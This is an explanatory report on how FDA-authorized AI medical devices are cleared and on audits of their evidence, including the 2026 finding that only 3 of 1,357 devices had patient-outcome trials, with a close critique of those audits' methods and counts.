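# Evidence for FDA-Authorized AI Medical Devices: The 2026 Finding and Earlier Audits

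## How AI devices are authorized and what counts as evidence

AI-enabled medical devices use artificial intelligence, today mostly machine learning, to help diagnose, monitor or treat patients. Some are stand-alone programs, such as software that searches brain scans for signs of a stroke. Others are functions inside a machine, such as an algorithm that removes noise from an MRI image. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell these devices, and by mid-2026 it had listed more than 1,600 authorizations.

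Since 2021, several research groups have published audits of these devices, which count the existing evidence across many devices without testing them. One audit, published in PLOS Digital Health in August 2026, found tests on patient outcomes for only 3 of 1,357 devices. To interpret that count, readers need to know what the FDA requires of companies and what the public records contain.

### Three routes to the market

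Any type of device not on sale before May 28, 1976 starts in class III, the highest-risk class, even if it is harmless. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) sets out this rule and explains how a device can leave class III. A device that stays there needs premarket approval (PMA), the most demanding route, in which the company must show that the device is safe and effective without relying on a comparison with another product.

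De Novo classification is for a device of low to moderate risk that has no counterpart on the market. The FDA moves the device into a lower class and usually sets "special controls", which are testing and labeling rules for every later device of the same type. For software that flags urgent scans, the controls require test results showing "effective triage", such as a shorter time until a clinician reviews the image, but not evidence that patients recover better.

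Nearly everything else goes through 510(k) clearance. The applicant shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally marketed (the predicate). The FDA explains this phrase on an archived page as "at least as safe and effective as the predicate". The new device must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions. The FDA calls this standard "comparative" in *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* and says that submissions may include clinical data "as appropriate". Many submissions contain no study of patients receiving care with the device.

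"FDA-authorized" covers all three routes, but nearly all authorized AI devices came through 510(k). Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, reviewed all 1,614 entries on the FDA's list and found that 1,553 (96.2%) were 510(k) clearances, 40 were De Novo grants and 21 were premarket approvals. Alshahrani cautions against reading this as weak oversight, since 510(k) is the ordinary route for moderate-risk devices of every kind. But it does mean that manufacturers brought most AI devices to market by showing they were substantially equivalent to an earlier device.

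### A chain of predicates

ContaCT, a stroke tool, is the first device in one long chain. It searches CT angiograms, scans in which injected dye makes the brain's arteries visible, for a blockage in a large artery. If it finds one, it sends an alert to a specialist's phone while the radiologist reads the scan as usual. The FDA granted its maker, Viz.ai, a De Novo classification in February 2018. The decision summary, which the software firm Innolitics republishes as *DEN170073 · Viz.Al, Inc. · QAS · Feb 13, 2018 · Radiology*, describes a test on 300 archived scans.

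Six months later the FDA cleared Aidoc's BriefCase, with ContaCT as its predicate. BriefCase looks for bleeding rather than a blockage, and it uses CT scans taken without dye. In the summary in Innolitics' *K180647 · Aidoc Medical , Ltd. · QAS · Aug 1, 2018 · Radiology*, Aidoc argued that the indications differed only "slightly", because both programs flag urgent head scans for a clinician. Aidoc tested BriefCase on 198 archived cases. In March 2020 Viz.ai won clearance for a bleeding detector, Viz ICH, by citing both ContaCT and BriefCase. According to Innolitics, Viz ICH was tested on 261 archived scans.

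Each applicant ran a new accuracy test, so the later products did not rely only on the first product's evidence. But none of these tests measured patient outcomes, and comparison with a predicate gave later applicants no reason to measure them. The comparison can also become further removed from ordinary care when the predicate is itself an AI product. For example, the FDA (2026) cleared an Aidoc program that flags brain aneurysms, with the firm's own earlier version as the predicate. Aidoc reported that the new version sent alerts in 45 seconds on average, compared with 252 seconds for the old one.

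When the FDA authorized ContaCT, it also created a product code, which is its label for a type of device. Alshahrani found 85 later clearances under that code, from 27 groups of manufacturers. Some may not have named ContaCT as a predicate, but all are subject to the special controls the FDA wrote for it.

### The FDA device list

Most audits start from the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices. The agency compiles the list mainly by searching its own published documents for AI-related terms, so it can miss a device whose documents never mention AI. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* warns that the list is not comprehensive. Updates have also been irregular, and FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* noted a gap of about nine months before July 2025.

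Annual authorizations on the list rose from 18 in 2016 to 114 in 2020 and 335 in 2025. Alshahrani reports average growth of 35.3% a year. The table shows how the mix changed over this period.

| Period | Authorizations | Per year | Radiology | De Novo or PMA | Imaging systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2015 | 42 | 2 | 35.7% | 26.2% | 9.5% |
| 2016–2019 | 190 | 48 | 62.1% | 6.3% | 14.2% |
| 2020–2022 | 405 | 135 | 85.7% | 2.5% | 29.6% |
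| January 2023–June 2026 | 977 | 279 | 76.8% | 2.9% | 25.4% |
| All | 1,614 | | 76.2% | 3.8% | 24.7% |

The older audits cover a small part of today's market. Only 346 of the 1,614 entries, about a fifth, date from 2020 or earlier.

Totals for recent years also change slightly over time, because the FDA adds a device to the list only once its summary is public. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) counted 331 authorizations for 2025, using the list as downloaded in March 2026. By October, when Alshahrani copied the list, the total for 2025 was 335.

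The FDA does not appear to have authorized any device built on generative AI, such as a chatbot, so far, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

Each entry in the list gives the decision date, submission number, device name, company, review panel (roughly, the medical specialty) and product code. Golshani and Joseph (2026), in *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*, point out that the list omits, among other things, the patients a device is meant for, how well it performs and what happened after it went on sale. Counting evidence therefore requires linking the list to another record, and the choice of record affects the count.

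### Entries, devices and scanners

Each entry on the list is an authorization rather than a product, so a device gets another entry when a company changes it enough to need a new clearance. Alshahrani merged entries that shared a manufacturer and a cleaned-up product name, which reduced the 1,614 entries to 1,195 devices and Aidoc's 35 entries to six.

Whether that is the better denominator depends on the question. Most of Aidoc's entries are clearances of its triage software for different findings, and an accuracy test for brain bleeds doesn't show how well the software detects aneurysms. For someone counting tests, 35 may be closer to the truth than six. Matching by name can also overcount devices. Viz.ai renamed ContaCT "Viz LVO" after the De Novo grant, according to Innolitics, and obtained another clearance under the new name in 2022, so a rule based on names would probably count the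 two as separate devices. Alshahrani calls the merging approximate, and it hardly changes the shares for radiology and 510(k).

About a quarter of the entries on the list (399) are imaging systems: 136 ultrasound machines, 103 CT scanners, 100 MRI scanners and some smaller groups. Alshahrani sorted them by product code without reviewing each device, so a few may be accessories. The AI in these machines typically sharpens the picture, cuts noise or helps position the patient, and it gives no diagnosis of its own. An audit that divides by the whole list counts a noise filter without evidence the same as a stroke detector without evidence. Readers may disagree about whether that is reasonable, but it lowers the percentage of devices found to have evidence.

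### The FDA summary and the records after sale

For most authorizations, the public can read an FDA summary that describes the device and the testing behind its authorization. In a 510(k), the company writes the summary. The FDA says on the list's page that the summaries "do not include most of the information that may be submitted in an application", and an average 510(k) submission now runs to more than 1,000 pages.

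Even published summaries can be missing important details. The ContaCT summary reports that the tool exceeded its accuracy targets, but the FDA blacked out the targets. Aidoc's January 2026 aneurysm summary gives more detail, listing 544 archived cases from six US hospitals or clinics and a goal of 80% for both main measures of accuracy. Missing details matter for every audit that relies on summaries. If a summary omits the number of hospitals, an auditor can only record "not reported", whether the company tested at one hospital or ten.

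Recalls and MAUDE reports are two other kinds of record, made once a device is on sale. A recall is a correction or removal of a marketed device, usually started by the manufacturer. Many recalls involve a software fix or a new instruction, and the device stays in use. MAUDE is the FDA's public database of reports of device malfunctions, injuries and deaths. Both kinds of record cover problems that someone noticed and reported, so they cannot show that a device helps.

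### One stroke tool, three kinds of test

Suppose a company builds a tool like ContaCT, which flags blocked brain arteries and alerts the stroke team. The cheapest way to test it is a retrospective study, which uses data collected before the study began. The company obtains 300 archived scans from two hospitals, which makes the test multi-site, meaning that its data come from more than one hospital or clinic. Specialists decide which scans show a blockage, and the company compares the tool's output with their decisions.

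Sensitivity is the share of real blockages that the tool flags, and specificity is the share of scans without a blockage that it does not flag. ContaCT's sensitivity was 87.8% and its specificity was 89.6%. Both figures depend on where the company sets the alarm threshold. The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a test separates the sick from the healthy across all possible thresholds, on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). ContaCT's AUC was 0.91.

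A result like this would show that the software can find blockages in scans like those in the test, but it is less clear how well it would do so in a working hospital. The study's criteria allowed the company to exclude scans with metal artifacts, missing slices or badly timed dye, and roughly half of ContaCT's test scans contained a blockage. At that rate, about nine alerts in ten are correct. In a hypothetical hospital where one scan in ten shows a blockage, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce about 88 correct alerts and 94 false ones per 1,000 patients.

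Viz.ai also compared alert times. Radiology reports gave the time a specialist was notified in only 85 of the 300 cases, and ContaCT had caught a blockage in 44 of those. In these 44, the average time from scan to notification was 58.7 minutes in ordinary care and 7.3 minutes with ContaCT. The FDA acknowledged that the subset might bias the result, but judged the difference too large for bias to explain.

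Time to notification and diagnostic accuracy are surrogate endpoints, measures that stand in for an effect on health. To link faster notification to better health, the FDA relied on published research, including an estimate that each minute saved before treatment gives a patient 4.2 more days of healthy life. At that rate, notification 51 minutes earlier would add about seven months, but only if treatment also starts 51 minutes earlier, and only for patients whom doctors can treat. If the operating team is at home or the transfer ambulance is late, the patient may gain nothing from the faster alert.

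A prospective study comes closer to clinical practice. It tests a device on patients enrolled, or data collected, after the study began. The company might switch on its tool at four hospitals and follow every suspected stroke from that day, including those with blurred scans. This would show how often the tool fails on ordinary patients, how many false alerts staff receive, and whether they act on the correct ones.

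A before-and-after comparison would leave open whether the tool caused any improvement, because hospitals seldom change one thing at a time. AuntMinnie's *Viz.ai highlights study results presented at ISC 2026* describes a study at one California hospital where stroke patients' average wait for transfer to a larger center fell from 202 minutes to 113 after the hospital adopted Viz.ai's platform. The hospital had combined the software with standardized transfer rules and a partnership with the larger center, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop was due to the software.

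A randomized trial is a prospective study that deals with this problem by assigning patients or sites at random to care with or without the device. For a tool that changes how a whole stroke team works, the company would probably randomize hospitals, then count deaths and disability after, say, 90 days. These are patient-centered outcomes, meaning results that patients experience, such as death, serious illness, daily function or quality of life. If fewer patients died or became disabled in the hospitals with the tool, and the difference was larger than chance would explain, the tool would be the likely cause.

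Such a trial is far larger than a test on 300 scans. Suppose half of patients with a blocked artery normally die or become dependent on others, and the tool cuts that to 45%. The standard formula gives a trial size of about 3,100 of these patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if the trial randomizes hospitals. Even then, the result would apply only to the version tested, in hospitals like those that took part. A finding of no benefit would also be hard to interpret, since the software might have worked perfectly in hospitals that could not treat anyone sooner.

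How a study assigns patients is a separate choice from what it measures. For example, a company could randomize 40 hospitals and record only minutes to notification. That study would be strong evidence of faster alerts and would count in an audit of randomized trials, but not in an audit of patient-centered outcomes.

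## Trial registries: the August 2026 count of 3 in 1,357

The count of 3 in 1,357 comes from *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026). The work came out of MIT Critical Data, an international research consortium that the intensive care doctor Leo Anthony Celi founded in 2014, according to *Global Effort to Overhaul Regulatory Framework for AI Medical Devices* (Borfitz, 2026).

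The team searched ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public registry of studies on people, for evidence. Researchers post a study's plan there, ideally before enrolling anyone, and name its primary endpoint, the main result the study is designed to measure. Each study gets a number beginning with "NCT". The registry is useful to auditors because it includes unpublished studies. But companies can test a device without registering the study, and auditors have to match each registered study to an authorized device. Most of the doubts about the figure of 3 concern this matching.

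### How the researchers counted

The August 2026 count combined the FDA device list with AI Central, a catalog kept by the American College of Radiology, as of December 5, 2025. Removing duplicates by manufacturer, device name and FDA submission number left 1,357 devices.

The cutoff is a little earlier than the FDA's December update suggests. Murphy reported in *Dozens of new AI-powered devices make FDA's list of approvals* that the FDA updated its list in the first week of December, but the new entries ran only to the end of September. Murphy put the number of radiology devices on the updated list at 1,039. Abulibdeh's team had 1,059, and the extra 20 may have come from the radiology catalog.

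The search for evidence then had three steps:

1. A program searched PubMed, a public index of medical papers, for each device's name and manufacturer together with words for patient outcomes (mortality, morbidity, length of stay, readmission and complications).
2. Another program collected trial numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summary pages, some of which link to ClinicalTrials.gov. Reviewers checked these links by hand.
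3. The team searched PubMed for papers tagged with those trial numbers.

Reviewers read the registry record of every trial found this way and noted its size, sponsor, exclusions and primary endpoint. They took missing details from published papers and posted results.

The team defined patient-centered outcomes in advance and applied the definition only to the primary endpoint. The definition covered death, major illness such as a stroke or heart attack, serious adverse events, hospital admissions, quality of life, daily function, and symptoms that affect daily life. The team classified sensitivity, specificity, AUC and most physiological measurements as surrogate endpoints, and workflow measures as process endpoints.

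This rule would exclude a stroke trial with time to treatment as its primary endpoint and deaths as a secondary one, even if fewer patients died with the tool. But a study could satisfy the rule by checking whether a device causes serious adverse events, without testing whether it makes anyone healthier.

### What they found

Of the 1,357 devices, 34 (2.5%) were linked to a registered trial. Twelve had results posted on ClinicalTrials.gov, and 12 had a peer-reviewed paper from the trial. Three (0.2%) had a trial with a patient-centered primary endpoint.

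The researchers don't report how many of the 34 trials had finished. Some of the 22 without posted results may therefore have had nothing to post yet, which weakens the paper's suggestion that companies report selectively.

| Specialty | Devices with a registered trial | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 3 of 1,059 | 0.3% |
| Neurology | 6 of 62 | 9.7% |
| Cardiovascular | 12 of 126 | 9.5% |
| Anesthesiology | 0 of 22 | 0% |
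| Other | 13 of 88 | 14.8% |
| All | 34 of 1,357 | 2.5% |

Radiology accounts for 78% of the devices but only 9% of the trials. In the other specialties combined, 31 of 298 devices (10.4%) had a trial, so the overall share is low mostly because of radiology. Radiology devices have few registered trials probably partly because companies can test imaging software on archived scans and have little need to register a study that enrolls nobody. The maker of a wearable heart monitor, by contrast, usually has to recruit people to wear it.

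Of the 34 trials, 28 had diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate as their primary endpoint, and three had a process endpoint. This partly reflects what the devices are for, since 20 of the trials concerned diagnosis, seven concerned screening, and only three concerned treatment.

Most of the trials were small. Nine enrolled fewer than 100 people, 16 enrolled between 100 and 500, and nine enrolled more. The hypothetical stroke trial in the previous section would need about 3,100 participants. Companies sponsored 32 of the trials, and 23 took place only in the United States.

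Nine trials reported results for at least one subgroup of patients. Five reported them by sex, four by age, three by race or ethnicity, and none by language. A device could therefore perform worse for one of these groups without the trial record showing it.

The paper also gives the share of trials in each specialty that excluded certain patients, but some of these percentages are based on very few trials. For example, co-author Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez says in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* that a third of radiology trials excluded pregnant women. That is one of three trials. The figure for cardiovascular trials, 42%, is five of 12.

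### The three outcome trials

Abulibdeh and colleagues do not name the three trials in the article. Their spreadsheet lists every trial by number, and the columns they describe cover specialty, design, sample size, location and exclusions, but not endpoints or results.

They also leave it unclear whether the three trials had produced any results. The team included registered trials "regardless of publication or results posting status" and classified them by primary endpoint, so a trial could count before it had finished enrolling patients if its planned primary endpoint was deaths. Yet the paper's title describes the three devices as "actually tested", and its funnel diagram places them below the 12 published trials, as if they were a subset.

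Several other counts in the paper are also three, so they are easy to confuse. The 3 in 1,059 for radiology refers to trials with any primary endpoint, so it doesn't mean that three radiology devices had outcome trials. The three trials of treatment guidance are not necessarily the three outcome trials.

Because the count is so small, each judgment about an endpoint matters. The team did not measure how often its reviewers agreed, reasoning that the items they extracted, including endpoint type, were mostly factual. But the type isn't always obvious. Under the classification rule, length of stay is a process measure unless it is linked to a clinical event, while the paper's recommendations list it among patient-centered outcomes. Moving all three process trials into the patient-centered group would double the count to six, or 0.4% of devices.

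### Inconsistencies in the paper

The paper's abstract describes all 34 trials as prospective, but its table of trial designs lists four of them as retrospective. Those four may have been studies of old data that researchers registered before starting the analysis. Without them, the share of devices with a prospective trial falls from 2.5% to 2.2%.

The abstract also reports that 62% of studies were observational: researchers recorded what happened without assigning anyone to a treatment. That would be about 21 of the 34, but neither the results text nor the tables give this breakdown. The methods section states that the supplement breaks down the devices by route to market, but according to the limitations section, the team did not systematically extract the route for every device.

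According to the paper's references, the team consulted the FDA list, AI Central and ClinicalTrials.gov in July and August 2025, months before the December cutoff. The team must have updated the device list after July, because the FDA's list had only 1,247 entries that month. Kavishwar and Lotter (2026) used those entries to build the search engine described in *FDA AI Search*. It is unclear whether the team also repeated the trial search.

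None of this would change the main finding much, but it makes the count harder for another group to reproduce and is a reason not to rely on the smaller percentages.

### Changing the denominator

Leaving imaging systems out of the denominator, because few people would expect a company to run a trial with deaths as the endpoint for a scanner's noise filter, raises the share only from 0.2% (3 of 1,357) to 0.3% (3 of roughly 1,020). This assumes that about 335 of the 1,357 devices are imaging systems, the same share, about a quarter, as in the entries Alshahrani analyzed.

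Repeat authorizations of the same product could also inflate the denominator. The team removed duplicates, but each authorization has its own submission number, and the total of 1,357 is close to the length of the FDA's list at the time, so most repeat authorizations probably stayed in. Alshahrani merged 1,614 entries by name into 1,195 products, of which 270 were imaging systems. The table applies those proportions to the 2026 count.

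| What the denominator includes | Approximate number | Share with an outcome trial |
|---|---|---|
| All devices in the study | 1,357 | 0.22% |
| All except imaging systems | 1,020 | 0.29% |
| Products, with repeat authorizations merged | 1,005 | 0.30% |
| Products except imaging systems | 780 | 0.39% |

The share stays below half a percent even with the smallest denominator. Missed trials could change it far more than the choice of denominator does. If the search found only one in ten of the outcome trials that exist, the true count would be 30, or 2.2% of all 1,357 devices, which is still low but ten times the published figure.

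### Trials the search could miss

Timing is probably the largest problem. A company that tests its product on patient outcomes often does so after authorization, once hospitals are using it, so the FDA would have no reason to link to the trial on the device's page. Only the first PubMed search in the team's method could find such a trial directly. Abulibdeh and colleagues don't report how many papers that search returned or whether any contributed to the 34.

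The locations of the 34 trials also suggest that the search missed some. Ten were international and one had an unclear location, but none took place entirely in one country outside the United States. Companies sell many of these products in Europe and Asia, and researchers there run trials of them. The paper's introduction cites one such trial, MASAI, which tested AI in Swedish breast cancer screening and apparently isn't among the 34.

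The search may also have missed devices that did not come through 510(k), because the methods section mentions only 510(k) summary pages as the source of trial numbers. De Novo and premarket approval devices make up only about 4% of the FDA list, but they are more likely to have clinical trials because they cannot rely on a predicate.

The authors acknowledge several of these gaps: they may have missed manufacturers' internal studies, did not systematically search for unregistered studies, and could not open every 510(k) summary in full. Kavishwar and Lotter's search engine drew on the public summary for each of the 1,247 devices then listed, so the trouble opening summaries may have been technical rather than a lack of documents.

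A search for trial numbers misses some prospective testing, and an audit of the FDA summaries themselves gives some idea of how much. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) examined the summaries of 691 devices authorized up to July 2023. Fifty-three cited prospective data, including four that also cited retrospective data. That is 7.7% of the devices, compared with the 2.5% that had a linked trial in the 2026 study. Both figures can be right, because prospective data need not come from a registered trial. But nearly all of the 691 devices should also be among the 1,357, so at least some of the 1,323 devices without a linked trial had been tested on newly collected data.

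The two studies differ much more on publications. Lin and colleagues looked up each device in two indexes of medical papers and found relevant peer-reviewed research for 272 of the 691. The 2026 study reports publications for 12 of 1,357, but it counts only papers that the team traced from the 34 trial numbers. Its abstract can be read as saying that only 12 devices have a published study of any kind. Even if no device authorized after July 2023 had a paper, the 272 devices that Lin and colleagues found would be 20% of the 1,357. Most of the papers on those 272 devices probably concern accuracy, so they do little to change the count of outcome trials.

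A narrower audit points the same way. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found a formal prospective trial reported for five of 61 devices (8.2%) that went through ordinary 510(k) review. The FDA's orthopedic panel had reviewed only eight of the 1,614 entries that Alshahrani analyzed, so other panels, probably radiology in many cases, must have reviewed most of these devices. Five trials is a lot for orthopedic devices alone, given that the 2026 search found three in all of radiology.

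Reading the summaries, though, turned up hardly any more evidence on patient outcomes. Lin and colleagues found such data for 3 of their 691 devices, or 0.4%. They counted any mention of patient outcomes, not just primary endpoints, and their examples include vital signs, which the 2026 rule would probably treat as a surrogate. Their three devices may also differ from the three in the 2026 count. Still, two teams using different methods found almost no outcome evidence in the FDA's public documents, so it is fairly safe to conclude that companies rarely present such evidence publicly when they seek authorization. The 2026 count is much weaker evidence about what companies and hospitals have tested after authorization.

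### "No trial found" and "not tested"

The team found no registered trial with a patient-centered primary endpoint for 1,354 devices, but its method cannot distinguish between several possible reasons. A device's maker may never have studied patient outcomes, or may have done so privately. A hospital may have run a trial after the device went on sale, or a trial may have measured deaths as a secondary endpoint.

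The paper refers at one point to "the 1,323 devices with no registered trials at all", although the researchers could show only that they had found no trials for them. AuntMinnie reported that most of the tools "were not tested on patient outcomes prior to regulatory clearance". That wording suits a method that relies on the FDA's pages, but the researchers did not report which trials came before authorization and which came after. ASCO AI in Oncology's *FDA-Cleared AI Faces an Evidence Gap* (2026) is more careful, noting that the findings do not show the other devices to be unsafe or ineffective.

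Many devices may well never have been tested in an outcome trial, since a company with good results would have a commercial reason to publicize them. The earlier devices in a chain of predicates may not have been tested either. Rodrigo Gameiro, a physician who works with MIT Critical Data, told Borfitz that the group had traced one recent authorization back to a device that was already on sale when the modern rules took effect in 1976. Gameiro said nobody knows when the evidence for that device was last thoroughly assessed.

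A hospital considering a particular product can find out more than the audit did. Cajas Ordóñez advises buyers to ask the vendor for the trial's registration number and primary endpoint, and to ask whom the study excluded and whether its patients resemble their own. A vendor that has run an outcome trial should be able to answer in a few minutes.

The paper's two main examples of failure don't settle the separate question of whether untested devices cause harm. One is the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a 2021 evaluation cited in the paper, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and set off alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

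But the FDA had not authorized Epic's model at the time of that evaluation. The first AI sepsis tool the agency authorized was Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, MedTech Dive reported. By then the FDA had issued its 2022 guidance on such software, and hospitals were already using sepsis tools the agency had not reviewed. When the FDA later cleared a sepsis tool from Bayesian Health, company officials called it the first cleared AI device to detect sepsis before a clinician suspects it, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. Their claim suggests that the FDA had not already cleared Epic's model for the same purpose. The Epic case is evidence that a widely used AI tool can perform badly, but that tool had avoided FDA review.

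The other example is Watson for Oncology, which IBM sold to doctors as a source of cancer treatment recommendations. Abulibdeh and colleagues write that hospitals abroad adopted it "after FDA clearance", but they cite no FDA record. Without a submission number or decision document, there is no good reason to count Watson as an FDA-authorized device. The paper's two references on Watson concern how often its recommendations matched doctors' decisions, which was 12% of the time for stomach cancer in China and 33% in Denmark. Agreement with doctors wouldn't count as a patient-centered outcome under the paper's rule.

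## FDA summaries: audits of retrospective and multi-site testing

Unlike the trial registry used for the August 2026 count, FDA summaries also cover unregistered tests, including the accuracy tests on archived scans that many companies run before they apply. Several research groups have each read hundreds of these summaries and recorded, for each device, what kind of study the company ran and how many patients and hospitals supplied the data.

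Wu, Wu and colleagues published an early audit of this kind in 2021 and later condensed it into a policy brief, *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices* (2022). They read the summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA authorized between January 2015 and December 2020. They gave each device a risk level from 1 to 4, based on an FDA proposal, and counted levels 3 and 4 as high risk. The FDA's own risk classes would have been little help, because nearly all AI devices are in class II, the middle class. The FDA's current list has 304 entries for 2016 to 2020 alone, so the audit covered less than half of the authorizations now known from those years.

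Later audits are larger. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covered all 903 devices on the FDA list through August 2024. Lin and colleagues, whose count of prospective data appears in the previous section, had six people extract data on 691 devices, using a shared codebook and settling disagreements by discussion. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used the language model GPT-4.1 to read 1,227 summaries.

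These audits overlap heavily. Nearly all of the 691 devices should also be among the 903, and most of the 903 among the 1,227, so it makes more sense to treat the audits as repeated readings of the same documents than as independent samples. Their disagreements often come from differences in how the readers coded what they found.

### Retrospective and prospective tests

Wu and colleagues found that 126 of the 130 devices they reviewed had only retrospective studies, and that none of the 54 high-risk devices had a prospective one. The high-risk result is weak evidence that prospective testing varied with risk, because only four devices had a prospective study. If risk made no difference, all four would be low-risk about one time in nine.

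The larger audits found somewhat higher shares, as did the 2026 audit of orthopaedic devices.

| Audit | Devices | Authorized | With prospective testing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 130 | 2015–2020 | 4 | 3.1% |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 1995–July 2023 | 53 | 7.7% |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903 | up to August 2024 | 53 | 5.9% |
| *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* | 70 | 2017–February 2025 | 6 | 8.6% |
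| Li and colleagues | 1,227 | 1995–July 2025 | not given | about 10% |

In *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices*, Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues found references to prospective validation for fewer than 20% of 1,016 devices, but gave no exact figure.

Part of the spread comes from different definitions of a prospective study. In the policy brief, a study is prospective only if researchers collect and evaluate the test data while the device is in use. This is narrower than a definition that includes any test on newly enrolled patients, which a company can run before anyone uses the device in care.

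The brief also has no category for summaries that don't show when the company collected its data. Lin and colleagues put 386 of their 691 devices (55.9%) in such a category, and 252 of the other 305 had only retrospective data. So the 2021 team probably counted some devices as retrospective because their summaries gave no sign of a prospective study. HealthITAnalytics' *FDA Evaluations of Medical AI Devices Show Limitations* reports that the team found test data collected before the evaluation "for most devices", which also suggests that the timing wasn't always clear. The safest reading of "126 of 130" is that the researchers found no prospective study for 126 devices.

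The two totals of 53 in the table match by chance. Windecker and colleagues counted 41 non-randomized prospective studies and 12 randomized ones. They examined 212 more devices than Lin and colleagues but found no more prospective testing. Either none of the added devices had a prospective study, or the two teams read some of the same summaries differently.

Li and colleagues checked their model against the human labels from the 2021 audit and found 97% agreement on whether a study was prospective. The model labeled about three devices as prospective that the human readers had not, and it rejected one of the four that they had. The company behind that device had run its new tests on contrived samples (artificial ones prepared for the test), and the researchers agreed with the model's label. A few such judgments can change a count of four a lot, but accepting all of the model's labels would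 still leave the share of devices with prospective studies below 5%.

Randomized trials are rarer still. Lin and colleagues found six among 691 devices, or 0.9%. Their paper reports 1.6%, which is the share of the 368 devices with a stated study design. Windecker and colleagues found 12 among 903 devices, or 1.3%. Some of these trials may have measured accuracy or speed rather than patient outcomes.

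Most of the tests also left clinicians out. According to HealthITAnalytics, the endpoints in the 2021 audit did not include a comparison of clinicians working with and without the AI. A company can show that its software finds 88% of blocked arteries without showing that doctors who use it find more than they did before. Wu and colleagues give the example of clinicians misusing a decision-support tool by relying on it for the primary diagnosis. A test on archived scans could not reveal this misuse, though a prospective study might.

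### Devices with no clinical study

Some devices had no test on patient data. Windecker and colleagues recorded whether each summary reported a "clinical performance study", which included running the software on archived scans. They found one for 505 of the 903 devices (55.9%). For 218 devices (24.1%), the company stated that it had not conducted such a study, and for 180 (19.9%) the documents did not indicate whether it had.

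Li and colleagues got a similar result using a language model, which found some mention of clinical testing in 54% of summaries. Its answers on this question matched those of human readers only 81% of the time.

Windecker and colleagues don't report how many of the 218 devices needed a clinical study, so it is hard to say how worrying the number is. They point out that some products can show substantial equivalence without one, such as software that generates work lists and links scans in a hospital's image archive. A company can also test a noise filter on a phantom, an object built to imitate part of the body.

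*FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* covers a more uniform group. All 70 devices analyze images, mostly to plan operations or find fractures, and nearly half are for the spine. Of the 70, 16 (22.8%) had no clinical testing, 48 (68.6%) had a retrospective test, and six had a prospective trial.

The share of devices without a clinical test varied with the type of review. Four of the seven devices that went through a special 510(k) had no clinical test. A special 510(k) is a shorter review for a company that changes its own cleared device, so the company could have relied on tests of the previous version. But 12 of the 61 devices that went through ordinary 510(k) review had no clinical test either. Both De Novo devices had one, as expected for products without a predicate.

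The orthopaedic audit sorts every device into one of three groups: no clinical validation, retrospective testing or prospective testing. It has no group for unclear cases, so a device whose summary mentions no clinical study would probably count as "no clinical validation". Windecker and colleagues would have placed the same device among their 180 unclear ones. The two shares of untested devices, 22.8% and 24.1%, are therefore less similar than they look.

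### How many hospitals and patients

Wu and colleagues found reports of multi-site testing for 37 of the 130 devices they reviewed. They describe the other 93 as lacking public information on multi-site assessment, but that group appears to include four devices whose makers disclosed single-site testing. For the remaining 89, the number of sites was missing. Eight of the 37 devices were tested at only two sites, which leaves 29 (22% of the 130) with a reported test at three or more. The team also ran an experiment with chest X-rays to show how accuracy can fall at an unfamiliar hospital.

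In the larger audit by Lin and colleagues, only 127 of 691 summaries (18.4%) gave the number of sites. The median was four, and the middle half of the tests used two to seven, so at least three-quarters of the 127 tests, or about 14% of all the devices, were multi-site. This measure is stricter than the one in the 2021 audit, because a company that wrote "multiple US hospitals" without giving a number might not have qualified.

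Li and colleagues used a model to check summaries for any sign of multi-site testing, and it found some in more than half of recent ones. The model seems to report multi-site testing more often than human readers do. On the 130 devices from the 2021 audit, its labels matched the original ones 86% of the time. The published rates imply that it found multi-site testing for about 14 of the 93 devices the audit had not labeled multi-site, and missed it for about four of the 37 the audit had. Its total would have been around 47 devices instead of 37. In a separate sample of 78 devices, human readers' labels on these points matched each other 91% of the time.

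Many summaries also lack a sample size. It was missing for 59 of the 130 devices in the 2021 audit and for 368 of the 691 that Lin and colleagues examined. (Their abstract gives 385, but the percentage printed beside it, 53.3%, matches 368.) Where companies gave a number, the median was 300 in both audits. In the larger audit, the middle half of the tests had between 135 and 700 participants, and the full range was five to 374,160. The median for orthopaedic tests was 208.

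A test on 300 scans is large enough for a rough overall estimate. If half of the scans show the disease and the software finds 88% of those cases, the margin of error on its sensitivity is about five percentage points. The margin is much wider for smaller groups. If one patient in seven is Black, about 21 of the 150 patients with the disease would be Black, and the margin for them would be about 14 points. The software could miss cases among Black patients at twice the rate it does among others, and a test of this size could easily fail to show it.

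### Who the patients were

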